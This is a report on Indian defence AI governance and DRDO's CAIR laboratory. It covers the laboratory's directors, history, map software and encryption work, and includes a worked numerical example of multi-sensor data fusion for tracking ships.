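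Other organisations have their own AI projects. In February 2026, Rajnath Singh inaugurated Bharat Electronics' AI centre in Pune and its company AI policy, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Honble Raksha Mantri inaugurates Centre of Excellence for AI in BEL* (2026). *The Major Threat to India's AI War Capability* (Bordoloi, 2025) describes the Army's roadmap for bringing AI into operations by 2026–27, which includes plans for tools that condense long reports, recognise faces and combine drone and satellite feeds. A computing cloud for all three services is also under development. Parliament's defence committee welcomed it in December 2025 but urged the ministry to keep to its delivery dates, according to ETV Bharat's *High-power Computing AI Cloud Being Developed For Armed Forces* (2025).

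### The case against the two bodies, and for them

Critics mostly complain about fragmentation. Gowri credits the council and the agency with helping the services plan together, but also writes that defence and intelligence organisations all build their AI "in silos". These claims are hard to reconcile, and after more than six years the silos count against the agency in particular, which was meant to set common standards. She found no enforceable rules and no penalties for ignoring the existing guidance. She also complained that computing hardware reaches the forces so late that it is already out of date. Her paper gives no figures for the delays, so it is hard to judge how common they are.

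Bordoloi worries instead that India lacks home-grown technology and supply lines free from foreign interference. The ministry largely agrees. It told the committee that India depends on imported AI chips, that military data is scattered, classified and often not digitised, and that older tanks and aircraft are expensive to adapt. It also said that a proper system for preparing data would require changes to the government's general financial rules. Neither the council nor the agency could fix most of these problems alone, but the council could address at least part of the data problem, since the 2019 order made guidance on data sharing one of its duties.

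The ministry is worried about attacks on AI systems, including inputs designed to fool a model and tampering with its training data. An enemy who knew how a target recognition system was trained, or where it fails, could deceive it more easily. That risk justifies withholding technical details and perhaps the names of the units that use a system, but not the number of meetings, the agency's total spending or an updated count of projects. The ministry published such counts in 2022.

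Decentralised adoption also has advantages. DRDO's projects range from sonar and new alloys to soldiers' nutrition, and a central agency would have little to add to the choice of method in any of them. A service that finds its own uses for AI is more likely to use what it gets. However, services need common formats and test standards to exchange data or rely on each other's tests, and individual services have little reason to pay for those on their own.

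## Who has directed CAIR, and what did the laboratory do under them?

Eleven people have directed CAIR since October 1986. Rituraj Kumar, a specialist in military networks, took over on 28 July 2023 and very probably still holds the post in December 2026. The laboratory first worked on AI, robotics and control systems. A merger in 2000 added work on command systems, communications and secrecy. Its best-documented products since then are software for tracking ships and displaying military maps.

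### The directors

| Director | From | To | Approximate time in post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arogyaswami Paulraj | 17 October 1986 | 27 June 1988 | 1 year 8 months |
| S. Rajendran | 27 June 1988 | 26 June 1989 | 1 year |
| Mathukumalli Vidyasagar | 26 June 1989 | 28 March 2000 | 10 years 9 months |
| N. Sitaram | 28 March 2000 | 21 November 2006 | 6 years 8 months |
| V. S. Mahalingam | 22 November 2006 | 31 October 2012 | 5 years 11 months |
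| Sanjay Burman | 1 November 2012 | 31 March 2017 | 4 years 5 months |
| G. Athithan | 1 April 2017 | 1 June 2017 | 2 months |
| Manimozhi Theodore | 2 June 2017 | 31 May 2019 | 2 years |
| Upendra Kumar Singh | 1 June 2019 | 5 July 2021 | 2 years 1 month |
| Subrata Rakshit | 6 July 2021 | July 2023 (inferred) | 2 years 1 month |
| Rituraj Kumar | 28 July 2023 | In office on 2 July 2026 | 3 years 4 months, if still in post in December |

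The dates up to Rakshit's appointment come from DRDO's list of past directors. That list still shows Rakshit as serving "till date", so the end of his term is inferred from Kumar's start date. Someone else may have served briefly between them.

DRDO's website is a confusing guide to who runs the laboratory now. The contact list that DRDO prints beneath CAIR's duties is older still and has Singh as director, with Rakshit as his associate director. DRDO's biography of Kumar gives the date on which he took charge. The latest dated evidence is a small item in the September newsletter from DRDO (2026), which has "Dr Rituraj Kumar, OS & Director, CAIR" planting saplings with his staff on 2 July 2026. (OS stands for Outstanding Scientist, a senior grade.)

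Five months have passed since then, and Kumar may be close to retirement. According to his biography, he played in India's national basketball championships in 1983, which would make him roughly 60, the usual retirement age. But no successor is publicly known, and DRDO can extend a senior scientist's service.

CAIR has changed directors much more often in the past decade. Its first six directors served about five years each on average, while the five since April 2017 have averaged just under two. Four people have led CAIR since the ministry created the Defence AI Council and the Defence AI Project Agency, and five have led the agency.

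### The research years, 1986 to 2000

CAIR first worked on AI, robotics, cognition and control systems. Control is the study of making a machine behave as intended despite disturbances, such as keeping a robot arm on its path when the load changes. In 1986, AI mostly meant programs that reasoned from rules written by hand, and neural networks were tiny.

Paulraj, the founder, was a naval commodore and signal processing expert who had led development of a sonar for Indian warships. He later moved to Stanford University, where he helped invent MIMO, the use of several antennas at once to carry more data over a radio link. Modern Wi-Fi and mobile networks depend on it.

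Vidyasagar ran the laboratory longer than anyone else. He was a control theorist who had been teaching in Canada, and while at CAIR he wrote *A Theory of Learning and Generalization* (1997), a mathematical book about when a machine that has learned from examples will perform well on new ones. His research was close to the subjects in CAIR's name, artificial intelligence and robotics, which is less obviously true of the present director's. He left for Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest software company.

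The fields and next posts of Rajendran, Sitaram, Mahalingam, Burman, Athithan and Theodore are unclear. Athithan's two months as director look like a stopgap between longer appointments.

Upendra Kumar Singh has probably become DRDO's Director General for soldier support systems. DRDO's *Our Team* currently lists a man with the same full name in that post, and the September newsletter mentions him in that role on 7 July 2026. The promotion is also plausible because the CAIR director was already a senior scientist by 2021. No biography has been found to confirm that the same man held both posts.

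### The merger of November 2000

Eight months after Sitaram took over, DRDO moved three kinds of research group into CAIR from another Bengaluru laboratory, the Electronics and Radar Development Establishment. They worked on:

- command, control, communication and intelligence systems, which collect reports from the field, present them to commanders and carry orders back;
- communications and networking;
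- communication secrecy, meaning encryption and related methods.

Through the merger, CAIR became DRDO's main laboratory for military information technology in general. Under its charter, CAIR is to do research, design tactical command systems and information security, deliver finished systems to the forces and other government agencies, and transfer technology to Indian companies. The laboratory worked from several sites until 2006 and now occupies a 15-acre campus. DRDO says the laboratory has over 349 people, including more than 188 scientists, but does not date the figures or break them down by field, so the number working on AI is unclear.

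Kumar's background fits the merged laboratory better than the original one. He joined DRDO as a trainee in 1993, worked at the radar laboratory from 1994 to 2002 and has been at CAIR ever since. His biography lists command and control over networks, cyber security, military communications and the integration of large software systems, but does not mention AI. He may well have supervised plenty of AI work, and a director need not be an expert in everything the staff do.

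CAIR still works on encryption. In June 2026 it held a three-day course on post-quantum cryptography for 21 people from its own staff and six other DRDO organisations. Post-quantum cryptography uses encryption methods intended to withstand large quantum computers, which could break several methods in wide use today. Militaries have reason to start early because an enemy can record encrypted messages now and decode them once such a computer exists.

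This side of the laboratory also includes two earlier software projects, the secure operating system SecOS and NETRA, which intercepts online communications and searches them for chosen words. As NETRA shows, CAIR's customers include civilian security agencies, and its work can raise questions about privacy as well as weapons.

### How sensor fusion works

The Navy's Trigun system, for example, combines CAIR's older and newer subjects. It gathers information about ships, submarines and aircraft from coastal radars, civilian radars and satellites that pick up ships' identification signals. The Navy began this work itself in 1996 with a program for sharing sensor data among missile boats, and sped it up after the 2008 attack on Mumbai, whose perpetrators arrived by sea. CAIR joined to add data analysis and AI.

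Such a system needs multi-sensor data fusion, which combines many reports of the same object into one track, a running estimate of where the object is, how fast it is moving and what it is. Fusion software generally works in five steps, and CAIR's presumably does too.

1. **Align the reports.** A radar measures distance and direction, while a passive sonar, which only listens, usually gives just a direction. A ship's identification signal contains a position and a name. The software converts all of these to common coordinates and a common time, moving older reports forward along the object's estimated course.
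2. **Rule out impossible matches.** It compares each new report with the existing tracks and discards pairs that lie too far apart, given how inaccurate each sensor is.
3. **Choose among the remaining matches.** In a crowded shipping lane one report may fit three tracks. The software looks for the set of pairings that fits best overall, or keeps several possibilities open until more reports arrive.
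4. **Merge.** It combines the matched reports, giving more weight to the more accurate sensor.
5. **Maintain the tracks.** Reports that match nothing may start a new track, and the software drops a track that no sensor has confirmed for some time.

A simplified example shows steps 2 and 4. Suppose two radars each report a ship's distance along the same line from a harbour. The first gives 10.0 km with a typical error of 0.2 km, and the second gives 10.3 km with a typical error of 0.1 km. To test whether they have seen the same ship, the software divides the squared difference by the sum of the squared errors:

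(10.3 − 10.0)² ÷ (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.09 ÷ 0.05 = 1.8

A common cut-off is about 6.6, which two honest reports of one ship would exceed only about once in a hundred times. The score of 1.8 is well below that, so the match is plausible. The software then weights each report by one divided by its squared error, which gives 25 for the first radar and 100 for the second:

(25 × 10.0 + 100 × 10.3) ÷ (25 + 100) = 10.24 km

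The merged position is closer to the better radar's figure. Its typical error is 1 ÷ √125, or about 0.09 km, slightly smaller than either radar's alone. Real systems do this in two or three dimensions and also estimate speed. They usually use a Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts where the object will be and corrects the prediction with the next report.

The calculation assumes the two errors are independent. If both reports come from the same original source by different routes, the software counts one piece of evidence twice and overstates the certainty of its result. It can also swap the tracks of two ships that pass close together, and so identify a warship as a freighter. A captain can also switch off the identification signal or broadcast a false one.

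Pattern analysis can help with that last problem. A system that has learned how ships normally move can flag one that leaves its usual route, or a radar contact with no matching signal. Trigun's developers finished a first phase in 2012 and a second in March 2020, which demonstrated that the system could spot changes and forecast movements. In December 2020 it began processing more than 20 years of ship and aircraft records. It is unclear how often its warnings are right, and false alarms matter a great deal when thousands of vessels are at sea.

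### Systems that reached the forces

On 18 December 2020 Rajnath Singh handed over the Indian Maritime Situational Awareness System, which CAIR and the Navy designed together. It sends a common picture of the sea from naval headquarters to warships and includes tools for planning and analysis. Bharat Electronics is responsible for putting it into service. The evidence of its use is firmer than for most of the AI products the ministry launched in 2022, but AI is only one part of this command network.

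Bharat Electronics received another CAIR product, the map software INDIGIS, in 2018. It is unclear whether that transfer also included fusion software, which estimates where an object is. A geographic information system such as INDIGIS draws the object on a map and lets the user measure distances, check lines of sight or plan a route.

CAIR received approval to develop map software called INDIGIS in 2007. The armed forces had been relying on commercial map software, which had expensive licences, used proprietary data formats and ran mainly on Windows computers with Intel chips. INDIGIS also runs on Linux and Android, and has 136 functions for military users. Programmers can build it into other products, and about 15 systems in production reportedly use it. Systems associated with it include the maritime system, the Akash-NG air defence missile, the Arjun tank and DRDO's airborne radar aircraft.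 In 2022 DRDO licensed it to MicroGenesis, a private company in Bengaluru.

INDIGIS was transferred to Bharat Electronics eleven years and four directors after its approval. Mahalingam was in charge at the start and Theodore at the end, so it makes little sense to credit the software to either of them. The same is true of Trigun, which took more than a decade. CAIR's frequent changes of director since 2017 may therefore matter less than they would in an organisation with shorter projects, as long as the engineers stay.

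### Robots

There is much less evidence of military use for CAIR's robots. The laboratory built a six-legged walking robot, called a hexapod. Legged robots can cross rubble and steps that stop wheeled ones, but they are mechanically complicated and use a lot of power. The hexapod appears to have remained a prototype.

Muntra, an unmanned tracked vehicle built at an ordnance factory in Medak, is larger and closer to military equipment. It has links with CAIR, but DRDO's combat vehicle laboratory in Chennai led its development. Evidence that the Army regularly uses it is lacking. The Army does use Daksh, a bomb disposal robot that came from DRDO's engineering laboratory in Pune.

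Robotics is still one of CAIR's tasks. DRDO's description of the laboratory includes using advances in AI to make unmanned systems more autonomous. In practice, that could mean writing software for vehicles that other laboratories build, which would make CAIR's contribution hard for outsiders to identify.

### Whom the director answers to

CAIR's director reports to DRDO's Director General for microelectronic devices, computational systems and cyber security. Suma Varughese took that post in January 2022. Sheena Rani R has since succeeded her, but the date is unclear. *Our Team*, an undated page, lists Rani as Director General. The page must be from after 27 July 2026, because it also lists as a Director General a scientist who was still running a metallurgy laboratory on that date.

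The Director General in turn answers to DRDO's chairman. Jagannath Nayak took over that post in December 2026, Business Standard reported. The Department of Defence Research and Development is above the chairman, and the Defence Minister is above the department. A CAIR director who wants a decision from the minister must therefore first persuade several people, unless the minister asks for advice directly.

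Neither the council nor the agency is in this chain. The 2019 order covers CAIR's AI work in principle, but it does not let either body appoint the director, choose the laboratory's research or instruct its staff. Neither body appears in CAIR's charter. The contact list on the same page dates from Singh's time as director, after the order, so DRDO could have added them to the charter by then, though officials may have left an older text unchanged.

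CAIR has some ambition to influence technology policy, and says its work includes "driving the national debate" where that policy affects national security and self-sufficiency. Little of that debate seems to take place in public. CAIR's charter commits it to confidentiality under the Official Secrets Act. In July 2026, soldiers rehearsed a hostage rescue on its campus, and DRDO's newsletter described the campus as an installation of strategic importance.

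### The young scientists' AI laboratory

DRDO has a second AI laboratory in Bengaluru, which Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened in January 2020 as one of five laboratories for young scientists. Each works in a single field and has an age limit of 35 for everyone, including the director. The laboratories were meant to let young researchers try things without waiting for seniority.

On paper the two laboratories overlap, because CAIR's charter also covers basic research in AI. It would be sensible for the younger laboratory to develop new methods and for CAIR to build them into networks and command systems, where it has decades of experience. It is unclear whether DRDO divides the work this way.

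The younger laboratory's present state is also uncertain. DRDO's September 2026 newsletter lists correspondents at nine organisations in Bengaluru, including CAIR, but none at the young scientists' AI laboratory. The other four young scientists' laboratories are also missing from the list. They may be too small to have correspondents, or DRDO may have merged them into larger laboratories.
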